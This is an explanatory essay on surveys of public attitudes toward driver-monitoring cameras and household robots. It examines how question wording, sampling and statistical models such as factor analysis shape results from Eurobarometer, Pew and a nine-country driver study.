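# Public attitudes toward cars that monitor drivers' biometrics and toward robots in the home

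## What the surveys ask about and how to read them

A driver monitoring system uses sensors in a car, usually an infrared camera facing the driver, to assess whether the driver is attentive, awake or fit to drive. A domestic robot is a machine that moves around a home or handles objects in it, from a robot vacuum cleaner to a humanoid. Both put cameras, and often microphones, close to people in places where they expect some privacy. Pollsters, universities and safety institutes have asked the public about such machines since at least 2012. The results vary a good deal, partly because people disagree and partly because the questions describe different things.

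Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the European Union must have a distraction warning, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Service Public, the French government's information site, describes it as a camera behind the steering wheel and an audible alert. In the United States, buyers are more likely to encounter the camera as a branded feature. Subaru's version, DriverFocus, beeps three times at a distracted driver and displays a message to keep eyes on the road (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, 2025).

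Humanoid robots for the home are less established than in-car cameras. The robotics company 1X offers its humanoid, NEO, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned the first deliveries for 2026, mainly in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that NEO can unload a dishwasher and water plants, though it sometimes falls over. Tesla's Optimus is further off. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Elon Musk now blames hands, durability and AI for the delay. A driver who answers a survey about in-car cameras may therefore already own one, while nearly everyone who answers a question about humanoids is judging a video or a short description.

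### What a car can measure, and what it does with the result

Infrared light lets the camera work in the dark without dazzling the driver. In the simulator study *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025), a camera behind the wheel took 60 images a second, and software logged face direction, eye opening in millimetres and gaze angle. A monitoring system applies rules to such measurements. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), a car travelling at 50 km/h or more must warn a driver whose gaze stays well below the windscreen for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds.

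The *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, a European body that scores the safety of new cars, treats eyes closed for one to two seconds as a microsleep and for three seconds or more as sleep. Euro NCAP also tests head movements ("owl") and eye movements ("lizard") separately, because a system that tracks only the head would miss a driver who glances down at a phone while still facing forward.

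A camera aimed at the eyes has an obvious blind spot. Stress and mental workload may leave no distinctive mark on the face, which is why the engineers behind *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) want to add heart activity and the electrical conductance of the skin. Neither a chest strap nor an electrode is likely to please many drivers, and engineers have found ways to do without them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PhysDrive*, recorded 48 drivers on real roads in Guangzhou with the main contactless methods:

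- An ordinary colour camera picks up the slight, regular change in skin colour as blood flows through the face. Changing daylight disturbs it.
- A near-infrared camera copes better with changing light, but the pulse signal it receives is weaker.
- Radar registers the millimetre-scale movement of the chest with each breath and heartbeat. It produces no picture of the driver, but it costs more, and the vibration of the car interferes with it.

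The methods already work fairly well on the road. Fraunhofer FHR's *Vital Parameter Measurement* reports initial radar errors of about 0.5 breaths and under 8 heartbeats a minute. *Heart Rate Estimation Using FMCW Radar* (2025) describes a sensor in a sun visor that came about as close to a chest strap's readings as commercial wearables do. Measuring heart rate doesn't always require a new sensor. The supplier Smart Eye has added pulse and estimated breathing rate to its camera software, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Smart Eye introduces remote vital signs monitoring for driver monitoring systems*. A survey showing that people accept a camera that looks for drowsiness therefore doesn't show that they accept one that takes their pulse.

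Alcohol is harder to detect. A car can measure it in the breath or through the skin of a finger, or use a camera to infer drunkenness from glances, facial features and swerving. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, told Congress in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) that no technology in production could passively measure alcohol at the legal limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre of blood. A passive measurement is one that doesn't require anyone in the car to do anything, such as blow into a tube.

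Whatever the sensor, a car can use it to judge the driver's state, identify the driver, or intervene in the driving. There is no reason to expect people to feel the same way about all three.

A single device can both monitor a driver's state and identify the driver. The DriverFocus camera watches the eyes and head for distraction and drowsiness, and it also recognises the faces of registered drivers so that the car can adjust the seat and mirrors for them. Cox and colleagues note that the monitoring works without registration. Under EU law, a distraction warning system may use camera images but may not identify the person. The European Commission's text calls data "biometric" only when they allow or confirm the identification of a particular individual. In the broader everyday sense, a biometric signal is any measurement of the body, including gaze, eyelid closure and heart rate. A respondent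 asked about "biometric monitoring" could reasonably have either meaning in mind, but a camera used only to detect drowsiness fits just the broader one.

Interventions range from earlier warnings to preventing the car from being driven, and a driver could welcome a warning but still object strongly to a car that won't start. For a distracted driver, Euro NCAP awards points if the car triggers its collision warning or automatic braking at least 200 milliseconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. If the driver stops responding, it awards points to cars that can slow down and steer themselves to a safe stop. For sleep and microsleep, three quarters of the points are for intervention and one quarter for the warning. The US law behind NHTSA's report goes further and calls for technology that can "prevent or limit" operation of the vehicle when it detects impairment.

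### What a household robot can sense and do

"Robot" is an even looser word than "monitoring". A robot vacuum cleaner is an ankle-high machine that does one job. It senses walls and furniture well enough to get around them and often maps the floor, and some models have a camera.

Companion robots are for conversation. Thompson (2026), in *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000*, describes four models from the Las Vegas company Realbotix that are essentially armless torsos. They look far more human than a vacuum cleaner but are less useful around the house, and without arms they cannot pick things up.

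A humanoid household robot has a roughly human body and is designed to do several kinds of chores. According to Notebookcheck, 1X's NEO has two cameras, four microphones and three speakers, remembers all conversations, and can carry up to 55 pounds. Its hands sense touch and control their grip, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that it still needed reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores. For harder jobs, a 1X employee can control the robot remotely and see through its cameras.

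When a poll asks about "a robot in your home" without saying which kind, respondents have to decide what to picture. One person may picture a robot vacuum and weigh a little convenience against sharing, at most, a floor plan. Another may picture NEO, a heavy machine that records conversations and may let a stranger see inside the home. If both answer "somewhat comfortable", the pollster will count their answers together.

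### Who answers, and how precise the answer is

Statements about a whole population are best based on a probability panel, whose organisers recruit members by random selection, often from lists of addresses. Most online polls instead use an opt-in panel of volunteers, and the pollster weights their answers so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and education. Weighting can correct for having too few young people, but not for the possibility that people who enjoy online questionnaires are also more relaxed about technology than others of the same age. A reader poll on a website uses neither random selection nor weighting, so it measures only the opinions of readers who cared enough to vote.

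Owner surveys have a major advantage in that respondents know the product. For the DriverFocus study, Subaru emailed 200,000 owners and 3,475 (1.7%) completed the questionnaire, so readers can only infer what the other owners think.

Interviews are useful for finding the reasons behind people's attitudes. For *Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins*, Li, Yu and Yang (2026) interviewed 18 people aged 22 to 34 for about 100 minutes each. In interviews that long, participants can bring up considerations that no questionnaire writer had thought of, such as whether they trust the other people in the car. But 18 interviews can't show what percentage of drivers hold a view. If 9 of the participants disliked microphones, it wouldn't follow that half of all drivers do.

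Percentages from random samples usually come with a margin of error. Suppose a pollster draws 1,000 people at random and they split evenly on a question. The standard error of a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* people is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 1.96 × √0.00025 ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

If the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true figure. Chance affects both results when two such polls are compared, and the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points. A three-point gap between them could therefore be due to chance alone.

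The margin of error covers only random sampling error. Suppose half the population would accept a driver camera, and a question that mentions lives saved but not data adds five points to the result. The poll will then tend to show 55%, with a range of roughly 52% to 58%, which excludes the true figure. Interviewing 4,000 people shrinks the margin to about 1.5 points but leaves the five-point bias unchanged. A larger sample also doesn't correct the bias that arises if enthusiasts are more likely to reply. Opt-in panels aren't drawn at random, so a margin of error quoted for one depends on the assumption that weighting has made the sample representative.

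### What an answer measures

Even with a perfect sample, a survey's results apply only to the question people were asked. Interest in a product takes little commitment, and a person can find humanoids fascinating without wanting one at home. Comfort concerns how it would feel to live with the product. Support for a legal requirement is partly a view about other people, since someone who has lost a relative to a drunk driver may want sensors in every car and still resent the one pointed at their own face. Willingness to pay also depends on the household budget, which will decide the answer for many people at a price of $20,000. Behavioural intention is what people say they would do, so like the other measures it is a statement rather than a record of actual use. Some researchers combine answers about usefulness, ease and trust into a single "acceptance" score and fit a statistical model to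 it, which is convenient but can hide the differences between those answers.

Apparent support for monitoring depends on the survey question. In Cox and colleagues' survey of Subaru owners, 87% said they drove with the monitoring on every time or most times, 70% wanted it on their next vehicle, and 44% agreed that the alerts were annoying. Many people also seem to favour monitoring for other drivers. Among owners who used the system only sometimes or less, 39% wanted it again, but 68% thought it was a good idea for some drivers, such as young, novice or old ones.

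The 87% also calls for caution, because DriverFocus usually turns on whenever the car starts. Owners can turn it off permanently through a registered profile, but those who never change a setting count as users. EU rules have the same effect, since drivers must be able to deactivate the distraction warning or the system behind it, but the warning comes back at the next start. Leaving a system on when that is the default is weak evidence of enthusiasm, though switching it off is fairly strong evidence of dislike.

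### Telling a framing effect from a coincidence

Framing is the way a question or message describes a product, including its purpose, price, brand and risks. Suppose one poll finds 60% in favour of "a camera that detects drowsy drivers and prevents crashes" and another finds 40% in favour of "a camera that records your face while you drive". A 20-point gap is far too large to be chance, and the wording is a likely cause. But the polls probably also differed in month, country, panel and answer options, any of which could account for part of the gap. Offering "not sure" in only one poll could by itself shift both figures. The comparison therefore suggests a framing effect, but to prove one, a researcher has to divide a single group of people at random and change only the words.

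In *Regaining Trust*, Sandhaus, Choksi and Ju (2024) recruited 42 Americans with long-term health conditions or disabilities from Prolific, an online opt-in panel. They showed each participant different introductions to an in-car health camera, in random order: a block of legal text, a design that nudged users toward sharing their data, and a step-by-step explanation of the data use and the choices. Participants rated the step-by-step version the least creepy, and it scored 1.08 for trust in data use, against 0.30 for the nudge. Because the same people rated every version, differences between people cannot explain the result. But the designs differed in how much they explained, how much choice they gave and how far they misled, so the experiment does not isolate the explanation as the cause. Participants were also rating a mock-up on a screen, not a car they had paid for.

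Even careful studies can word their questions in a slanted way. When Li and colleagues piloted their interview, they found that the introduction and some of the questions focused too much on the negative side of the sensors, and they rewrote them. They had also left the word "privacy" out of the recruitment notices to avoid attracting people already worried about it. Few published polls give this much detail, and readers who see only the percentages cannot tell which way the questions were slanted.

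Familiarity, meaning knowledge of a product or experience with it, raises a similar problem. Of the Subaru owners who usually drove with the system on, 75% wanted it again, compared with 39% of the rest. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether using the camera made owners like it or whether owners who disliked it from the start turned it off. Buyers who hate the idea of a driver camera may also have chosen another car, which would leave them out of a survey of Subaru owners.

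Cox and colleagues also compare the 70% of owners who wanted the system again with the 61% in an earlier survey who said they would want something similar, and the 63% in another who supported it. They treat the higher figure among owners as some evidence that exposure raises support, but note that the samples were different. The question behind the 63% figure was also different, since supporting a system is not the same as wanting it in one's next car. A firmer test would put the same questions to the same people before they had the product and again some months later, include a similar group who never received it, and keep counting those who gave up on the product.

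## Early surveys on robots and cars, 2012 to 2020

Pollsters mostly asked about robots in general and self-driving cars when humanoid home robots were not yet available to order and driver-facing cameras were still rare. The largest series comes from the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. Its interviewers questioned about 27,000 people face to face in 2012, 2014 and 2017 (Special Eurobarometer 382, 427 and 460). Each wave had a new sample, so the series can show changes in overall opinion but not which people changed their minds.

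### Europe's view of robots

The interviewers first defined a robot as a machine that can help people with everyday tasks "without constant guidance or instruction", such as a co-worker on the factory floor, a robot cleaner or a machine for search and rescue. In 2017 they also showed respondents two photographs, one of a humanoid and one of a robot without human form, and explained that a blender or coffee maker did not count (Carradore, 2021, *Social Robots in the Home*). Respondents therefore had more information about what counted as a robot than people who hear only the word. But all the examples in the definition were useful machines, including one that saves lives, which may have raised the ratings a little.

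In 2012, 70% of Europeans had a positive view of robots. By late 2014 the share was 64%, and it had fallen in every country except Malta, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015). In 2017 it fell again, to about 60% of all 27,901 respondents. Carradore's figure for that year is 66.5% because it counts only the 25,343 people who gave an opinion. The 2017 question also asked about robots and artificial intelligence together, so some of the last drop may reflect feelings about AI.

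Views depended heavily on what the robot was supposed to do. The averages below come from *Are robots becoming unpopular?* (Gnambs and Appel, 2019), which puts all answers on a scale from 0 to 9, where 9 is the most favourable or comfortable.

| Question | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General view of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| A robot assisting you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| A robot providing services and companionship to elderly or infirm people | not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
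| A robot performing a medical operation on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4.5. People liked robots in general, but help at work was the only specific use that ever scored above the midpoint, and by 2017 it had dropped below.

The 2012 survey asked how people would feel about a robot minding their children or elderly parents. On the questionnaire's scale of 1 to 10, the average was below 2.7 in every age group of either sex. Two years later, the question was about robots providing "services and companionship" to elderly and infirm people, with no mention of children, and the average was about 4.4 on the same scale. Comfort with robots at work and in surgery changed by only about a tenth of a point over the same period, so the new wording probably explains the higher average, although the two wordings were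 not randomly assigned. The comparison can't show how much of the earlier hostility was about children and how much was about the idea of a machine "minding" anyone.

Housework drew much less opposition than care. When the 2012 survey asked where robots should be banned, 61% of British respondents named the care of children, elderly and disabled people, and 11% named domestic use, according to Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?* Respondents could pick only a few areas from a list, so the other 89% did not necessarily want robots in the home. Many may have thought domestic robots were a distant prospect. Only 8% of Europeans expected robots to be commonly doing household chores within five years, while 30% thought it would take about twenty years or more, TheJournal.ie reported. In the 2014 wave, a fifth of respondents said they would consider having a robot at home, according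 to euRobotics' *Eurobarometer survey on autonomous systems published by the EC*.

### Why opinion fell

Gnambs and Appel set out to test whether the decline was real and how large it was. They pooled the answers of 80,396 people from the 27 countries that took part in all three waves, and weighted them to match each country's population. For the general view, they added up three answers: whether the respondent felt positive or negative about robots, whether robots are good for society because they help people, and whether robots are necessary for jobs that are too hard or dangerous. To judge the size of a change, they divided the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. For the general view between 2012 and 2017:

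(5.79 − 6.20) / 1.93 ≈ −0.21.

For help at work, the figure was −0.30. Those shifts are modest, but they happened without any campaign to change attitudes, and Gnambs and Appel point out that such campaigns typically produce a shift of about 0.22.

The fall was steepest in some of the countries where robots had been most popular. In Sweden and Denmark, 88% had a positive view of robots in 2012, according to Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012). Sweden's average then dropped by 0.41 standard deviations and Denmark's by 0.28, although both remained well above the European average. The averages in Italy and Portugal barely changed.

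Gnambs and Appel explain the decline with the approach–avoidance conflict, an old idea from psychology. Something can both attract and repel a person, and the attraction tends to be stronger while the thing is far away. As robots come closer to daily life, people give more weight to the drawbacks. Gnambs and Appel also suggest that news coverage of robots taking jobs made people warier, especially between 2014 and 2017, when comfort with robots at work fell by most of a point.

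The job explanation fits the second period better than the first. The share of Europeans who agreed that robots steal people's jobs was 70% in both 2012 and 2014, yet positive views had already dropped six points by 2014. The approach–avoidance account fits the rest of the table poorly, since driverless cars and robot surgery were also coming closer and comfort with both rose slightly. Gnambs and Appel also speculate that people feel uneasy because they picture humanlike robots, which almost nobody had met. But in the 2012 survey, respondents thought a picture of a factory machine matched their idea of a robot better than a picture of a humanlike one helping in the home. Concern about jobs is the best supported of these explanations, but it has little to do with whether someone would let a robot into the house.

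The fall may not have lasted, either. In the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), more than 60% of respondents viewed robots and AI at work positively. The question differs too much from the earlier ones to extend the series, but the result is more positive than a steady decline would suggest.

### People who had already used a robot

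By 2014 one European in seven had used a robot at home, at work or elsewhere, up from one in eight. Robohub reported that 82% of these users had a positive view of robots, compared with 60% of everyone else. The overall share with a positive view still fell by six points as use rose. Even if using a robot added 22 points, two percentage points more users would raise the overall figure by less than half a point, far too little to offset that fall.

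Users were also more willing to buy a robot. Robohub reports that 29% of users and 7% of non-users would buy one, whereas euRobotics reports that nine in ten users would. The 29% figure is easier to believe as a measure of near-term buying. With one user for every six non-users, Robohub's figures imply that about 10% of all Europeans would buy a robot, which is consistent with euRobotics' statement that one in ten could get one within five years.

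The experience may not have caused the enthusiasm. Carradore's analysis of the 2017 wave controlled for age, sex, education, social class and general opinion of robots. With these controls, people who had used a robot at home scored only about 0.4 points higher, on the 10-point scale, for comfort with a robot looking after them in old age. People with a negative view of robots scored 2 points lower than those with a positive one. As with the Subaru owners, the data can't show whether the experience or the good opinion came first, which Carradore acknowledges. Controlling for opinion may also hide part of the effect of experience, since a good experience could itself improve someone's opinion of robots.

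### American households and the robot caregiver

Most of the European questions described a task in a single line, but Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017) gave its 4,135 U.S. respondents a detailed scenario. They read that older people often move into assisted living, and that a robot caregiver could let them stay at home. The robot would be available at any hour to help with chores, test vital signs, dispense medication and call for help in an emergency. It could also hold a conversation and keep a lonely person company.

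Pew Research Center's *Americans’ attitudes toward robot caregivers* (2017) found that 41% would be interested in a robot caregiver for themselves or a family member and 59% would not. Of those who would not, 54% mentioned the loss of human touch or compassion. A 70-year-old man wrote, "There is a difference between care, and caring!" Another 12% worried that the robot would make mistakes, and 6% thought that looking after relatives was the family's job.

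People who wanted the robot had more varied reasons. Among them, 21% expected better care than is available now, often because they had seen tired or underpaid human carers at work, and 15% liked the idea of staying independent for longer. One 61-year-old woman asked, "Could I get the one that does the chores?" Her question shows a weakness of the scenario, which combined a housekeeper, a nurse and a companion in one machine, so respondents could give only one answer for all three.

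Pew does not list privacy among the main objections. Where privacy does come up, it is a reason to want the robot. A 57-year-old woman wrote that a robot would have given her mother both help and privacy at home. Pew did not mention cameras or recordings in the scenario, but it then asked how people would feel if a human monitored the robot at all times through a camera. Of the respondents, 48% said this would make them feel better about it, 20% said worse, and 32% said it would make no difference. Among people aged 65 and over, 55% would feel better. Those who felt better evidently saw the camera as a check on the robot. The answers would probably have been different if the question had described a stranger looking into the bedroom, even though the equipment might be identical.

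People who had heard more about robot caregivers were more interested in them. Of those who had heard a lot, 70% were interested, compared with 48% of those who had heard a little and 35% of those who had heard nothing. But only 6% of Americans had heard a lot, and people who follow news about care robots may do so because the idea already appeals to them.

Older people, whom such a robot would serve soonest, were less enthusiastic than younger people. In Pew's survey, 38% of those aged 50 and over were enthusiastic, compared with 49% of younger adults. Carradore cites a survey by Kadylak and Cotten, also from 2017, in which 24% of 1,148 Americans aged 65 or older were willing to use an assistive robot. In Europe, Gnambs and Appel found that comfort with robots in elderly care dropped by about 0.2 points for each decade of age. Yet people in countries with more old people were somewhat more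 favourable to robots in general, which Gnambs and Appel attribute to a shortage of younger people to provide care.

In 2018 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, surveyed 2,021 internet users and found 20% interested in a robot that would clean the house and 68% not interested. Interest in robots for home security or for care was lower still. Even if everyone who gave neither answer had said yes, interest in the cleaning robot would have reached only 32%, compared with 41% for Pew's caregiver. This gap makes more sense if people judge a robot by the problem it solves than if they judge it by how close it comes to their bodies and their families. Pew described a robot that could keep a parent out of assisted living, while a cleaning robot saves some vacuuming. The samples and answer options also differed, so the wording can't explain the whole gap.

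### Cars that drive themselves and cars that know the driver

Early survey questions about cars were mainly about letting the car drive itself. The Eurobarometer asked people how comfortable they would feel travelling in a driverless car. *European Perceptions of Autonomous and Robotized Cars* (Fortunati, Lugano and Manganelli, 2019) reports that 35% were comfortable in 2014 and 39% in 2017. Both figures count scores of 5 to 10 on a 1-to-10 scale as comfortable, so they include some people who scored just below the midpoint of 5.5. In 2014, 42% were comfortable with a driverless vehicle carrying goods, more than were comfortable travelling in one.

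Other surveys found similar reluctance. Fortunati and colleagues cite a 2014 Pew survey in which 48% of Americans said they would ride in a driverless car and 50% said they would not. *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles* (Tennant, Stares and Howard, 2019) reviewed surveys from 2015 to 2017 and found that they typically showed discomfort. People seem more comfortable when there is a person in the vehicle. API Store's *Special Eurobarometer 496 expectations and concerns from a connected and automated mobility* summarises a later survey in which a majority said they would feel comfortable in an automated vehicle with a human operator supervising it from inside. Pew's respondents similarly preferred to have a human watching over the robot caregiver.

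None of these questions is about cars that monitor their drivers. A driverless car takes over the driving, whereas a driver monitoring system checks how well a person is driving. Someone who loves driving might reject driverless cars but tolerate monitoring, or resent both.

In 2013, the networking company Cisco surveyed about 1,500 people in 10 countries and found that 60% would provide biometric data in return for personalised security. That is more like unlocking a car with a fingerprint than having a camera track the driver's eyes for an hour. The survey also had only about 150 respondents per country, so even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of 8 points in each. A 2009 survey had asked about alcohol detection in cars, which is different again because the driver provides a measurement and may be prevented from driving as a result.

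In 2017 the pollster YouGov asked about a Toyota concept car that would read the driver's mood from social media. The answers are a poor guide to feelings about cameras and heart-rate sensors. Some people may accept a car that detects yawning but object to one that reads their posts, while others may mind the posts less because they are already public.

### Comparing the car with the robot

*AI Today, AI Tomorrow* (2017), a survey for the chip designer Arm, is a rare early example of asking the same people about both devices in the home and a car that intervenes when someone drives badly. Because one group answered both sets of questions, differences in the answers can't be explained by the car question happening to reach more nervous people. The two products still aren't equivalent, because an owner has to accept less from a device that waits for instructions than from a car that overrules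 the driver. Arm also sells chip designs for such products and had a commercial interest in finding the public ready for them, so the survey's descriptions of them deserve close scrutiny.

The Eurobarometer allows a similar comparison. In 2017 the same Europeans gave a robot companion for elderly or infirm people an average of 3.34 and a driverless car 2.87, on the scale of 0 to 9. The robot's lead had shrunk from 0.73 points in 2014 to 0.47. People who rated one higher also tended to rate the other higher. Gnambs and Appel report a correlation of 0.49 between the two ratings, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Fortunati and colleagues found that a person's attitude to robots predicted comfort in a driverless car better than age, sex or education did. These surveys seem to have partly measured how comfortable people are in general with machines that act on their own.

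People don't necessarily think of a car as a robot, however. Fortunati and colleagues asked 704 schoolchildren in north-eastern Italy to rate whether various devices were robots, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (for sure). A vacuum cleaner averaged 2.61 and a car 2.32. Older students also put the car near the bottom of the list. These were convenience samples of young Italians, but the result suggests one reason to be careful about applying attitudes toward robots to cars. Manufacturers can add sensors and software to a familiar vehicle gradually, with each new model, so owners can acquire them without deciding to buy a robot.

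The early surveys are even less useful for comparing driver cameras with domestic robots. The driverless-car question was about trust in the car's driving, and the care question was about comfort with a machine in a role people associate with human warmth. Neither covered who would see the data. In the 2014 Eurobarometer, 66% of respondents were concerned about privacy in connection with civil drones. People who thought of a drone as a flying camera had reason to worry about privacy, but the questions about the car and the robot gave them little reason to think of a camera.

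## Nine countries on cameras that watch the driver

The early surveys asked about self-driving cars, not about cameras pointed at the driver. Öztürk, Lehtonen and colleagues asked about these cameras directly in *Decoding acceptance of driver monitoring systems* (2026). In May 2024 they surveyed 9,025 drivers, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Germany, Spain, France, Japan, Poland, Sweden, the United Kingdom, the United States and China. A Finnish market research firm ran the online questionnaire, which took about eight minutes, and paid participants. The samples reflect each country's mix of ages and genders, but that does not make them random.

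### What the drivers read first

Respondents first read a paragraph saying that driver monitoring was coming to new cars and was expected in every new car in Europe from 2026. While the car was driving itself, cameras and sensors would track the driver's gaze and posture to judge whether the driver could take over again. The car would warn a driver who seemed unready. If the driver was unfit to take over, the car might act to protect everyone on the road, for example by stopping at the roadside.

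This system is more ambitious than a camera that beeps when a driver glances at a phone, because it intervenes as well as monitors. It is also part of a car that drives itself for some of the journey, which few respondents can have owned. Respondents had to rate the warning and the roadside stop together as one system, and Öztürk and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate reactions to the two.

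The description gave safety as the system's purpose and did not mention what happens to the images. The questionnaire, however, contained nine statements about the system recording facial images, companies passing them on or hackers stealing them. Respondents had to guess how likely any of this was. The safety message probably raised the usefulness ratings, and the nine statements may have increased worry. Everyone read the same text, so the survey can't show how large either effect was.

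### Mild approval, slightly stronger worry

The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the strongest agreement and 3 is the midpoint. The published scores for "annoying" and "distracting" are reversed, so the table shows them converted back to this scale.

| Statement about the system | Average |
|---|---|
| I would find it useful while driving | 3.30 |
| It would reduce the risk of an accident | 3.33 |
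| I can rely on it | 3.12 |
| It will be annoying | 3.05 |
| It will be distracting | 3.02 |
| I worry that it is recording my face | 3.31 |
| I worry that it collects too much personal information | 3.39 |
| I worry that the manufacturer will sell images of my face, for example to insurers | 3.35 |
| Hackers can easily get at the images | 3.37 |
| I would use a car that had it | 3.17 |
| I would be happy for it to monitor my driving | 3.13 |
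| I would take its advice | 3.32 |

Every average is within 0.4 points of the midpoint, but the standard deviation was about 1.1 for most statements, so many drivers agreed or disagreed quite firmly. In this sample, the worry about hackers was stronger than the belief in the system's usefulness by only 0.07 points. That difference is unlikely to be sampling error, which is only about 0.02 points on each average with nearly 9,000 answers. Citing the table as evidence of either approval or alarm would exaggerate the results.

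People were more willing to follow the system's advice than happy about being monitored. This makes sense, since a driver who would not have chosen the camera may still look up when it beeps.

One trust statement was about feeling more comfortable doing other things, such as looking at a phone, with the system on. It averaged 3.01, and agreement counted towards a driver's acceptance score. That scoring is reasonable if the car is driving itself, but in an ordinary car the camera is meant to discourage looking at a phone.

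### Why approval and worry get separate scores

Researchers use factor analysis to reduce a long list of answers to a few attitudes. They look for groups of questions that people tend to answer similarly. If drivers who find the system useful also tend to trust it, a single attitude could explain both answers.

Öztürk and colleagues randomly split their sample in half. In one half, they looked for groups among 19 statements and found two. The statements about usefulness, ease of use and trust mostly went together, and so did the nine about data. In the other half, they tested four models drawn from earlier research, starting with the simplest, in which one attitude explains all the answers.

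A one-factor model places every driver on a single line from hostile to enthusiastic, so worry has to fall as enthusiasm rises. The model gives each statement a loading, which measures how closely the answers follow that one attitude. Multiplying two loadings gives the correlation the model predicts between the statements. For "useful while driving" and worry about recording, the prediction is

0.672 × (−0.773) ≈ −0.52.

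Drivers' scores for usefulness and for worry about data collection correlate at only −0.145. Many drivers thought the system would help them but also disliked being recorded, so a single scale from hostile to enthusiastic cannot represent their views. The one-factor model, which uses such a scale, scored 0.466 on a standard index of fit, where 1 is perfect and the researchers wanted more than 0.95.

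A model with two factors, acceptance and concerns, reached 0.985. A six-factor model reached 0.994, but several of its factors were almost indistinguishable. For example, usefulness and trust correlated at 0.965, and worry about data collection and worry about security correlated at 0.991. Öztürk and colleagues therefore kept two scores, which correlate with each other at −0.17.

Part of the split may come from the wording. Nearly all the acceptance statements were favourable to the system, and all the concern statements were unfavourable. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, so they would score high on both, which would make approval and worry look more independent than they are.

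The statements "annoying" and "distracting" give some reason to suspect this. The researchers included them as measures of ease of use, which was part of acceptance, but worded them unfavourably. Responses to them were more closely associated with privacy worries than with acceptance. Drivers who expect the alerts to annoy them may also mind being watched, or people may respond similarly to any criticism of the system. Öztürk and colleagues accept that the wording may have had some influence. They dropped both statements for poor fit, and the final model contains no measure of annoyance.

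### Does privacy hardly matter?

The researchers then used the two scores to predict behavioural intention, which they measured with the last three statements in the table. Leaving out the very small terms for age and gender, the result is:

intention = 3.207 + 0.950 × (acceptance − average acceptance) − 0.071 × (concerns − average concerns)

If two drivers have the same acceptance score but one is two points more worried about data, the model predicts that the more worried driver's intention will be 0.142 points lower (2 × 0.071). One more point of acceptance raises predicted intention by 0.95 points. Öztürk and colleagues conclude that concerns have a small effect and that acceptance matters most. A carmaker might go further than this conclusion and decide to advertise the safety benefits and ignore privacy.

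That would be a mistake, partly because acceptance and intention may be almost the same thing. They correlate at 0.853, and even that understates the link, because a score built from a few survey answers always contains some noise. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the two scores' reliabilities multiplied together:

0.853 / √(0.90 × 0.82) ≈ 0.99.

For a driver, finding the system useful and reliable seems little different from being happy to have it. Chu, Yuan and Liu's *Privacy Concern and Acceptability of Driver Monitoring System* (2023), an earlier study of Chinese drivers, put intention in the same factor as usefulness and trust. If the scores measure nearly the same attitude, one will predict the other very well, and other variables will explain little more.

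The model also controls for acceptance, which includes trust, so its estimate of the effect of worry leaves out any effect that worry has through trust. Suppose a driver learns that an insurer might buy the images, stops trusting the system and no longer wants it. The worry caused the change, but the model attributes most of it to the fall in acceptance.

Without that control, concerns and intention correlate at −0.217. Both scores have a standard deviation of about 0.9, so a driver who is two points more worried would on average score roughly 0.45 points lower on intention, about three times the figure from the model. This may overstate the effect, since people who dislike the system for other reasons may be quicker to find fault with its handling of data. The link is still fairly weak, as worry alone accounts for under 5% of the variation in intention (0.217² ≈ 0.047).

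So privacy probably matters more than the 0.071 suggests, but less than whether people think the system works. Respondents could also easily set privacy aside, because they didn't have to choose between a car that deletes the images at once and one that sends them to the manufacturer, or pay for the difference.

### China and the other eight

| Country | Acceptance | Concerns | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
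| China | 3.762 | 3.278 | 3.780 |
| Spain | 3.380 | 3.509 | 3.361 |
| United States | 3.239 | 3.403 | 3.188 |
| Germany | 3.207 | 3.374 | 3.177 |
| United Kingdom | 3.149 | 3.431 | 3.155 |
| Poland | 3.199 | 3.565 | 3.123 |
| Sweden | 3.017 | 3.137 | 3.050 |
| Japan | 3.051 | 3.193 | 3.039 |
| France | 3.009 | 3.266 | 2.974 |

China scores well above the other eight countries on acceptance and intention. Intention scores among those eight differ by less than 0.4 points, and the gaps between Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States could be due to chance.

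Drivers in countries with more concern about data aren't consistently less willing to use the cameras. Spain ranks second for both concern and intention to use them. Swedish drivers worry least, but their intention is among the lowest, so unusual concern about data doesn't seem to explain their reluctance.

The paper also reports that country accounts for only 0.3% of the variance in intention. Readers could easily take this to mean that Chinese and French drivers feel much the same, which the table plainly contradicts. The 0.3% is what remains after the model has taken acceptance and concerns into account, and acceptance itself differs a good deal between countries. The gap between China and France shows how this works. Chinese drivers score 0.753 points higher on acceptance, and the model turns that into

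0.753 × 0.950 ≈ 0.72 points of intention.

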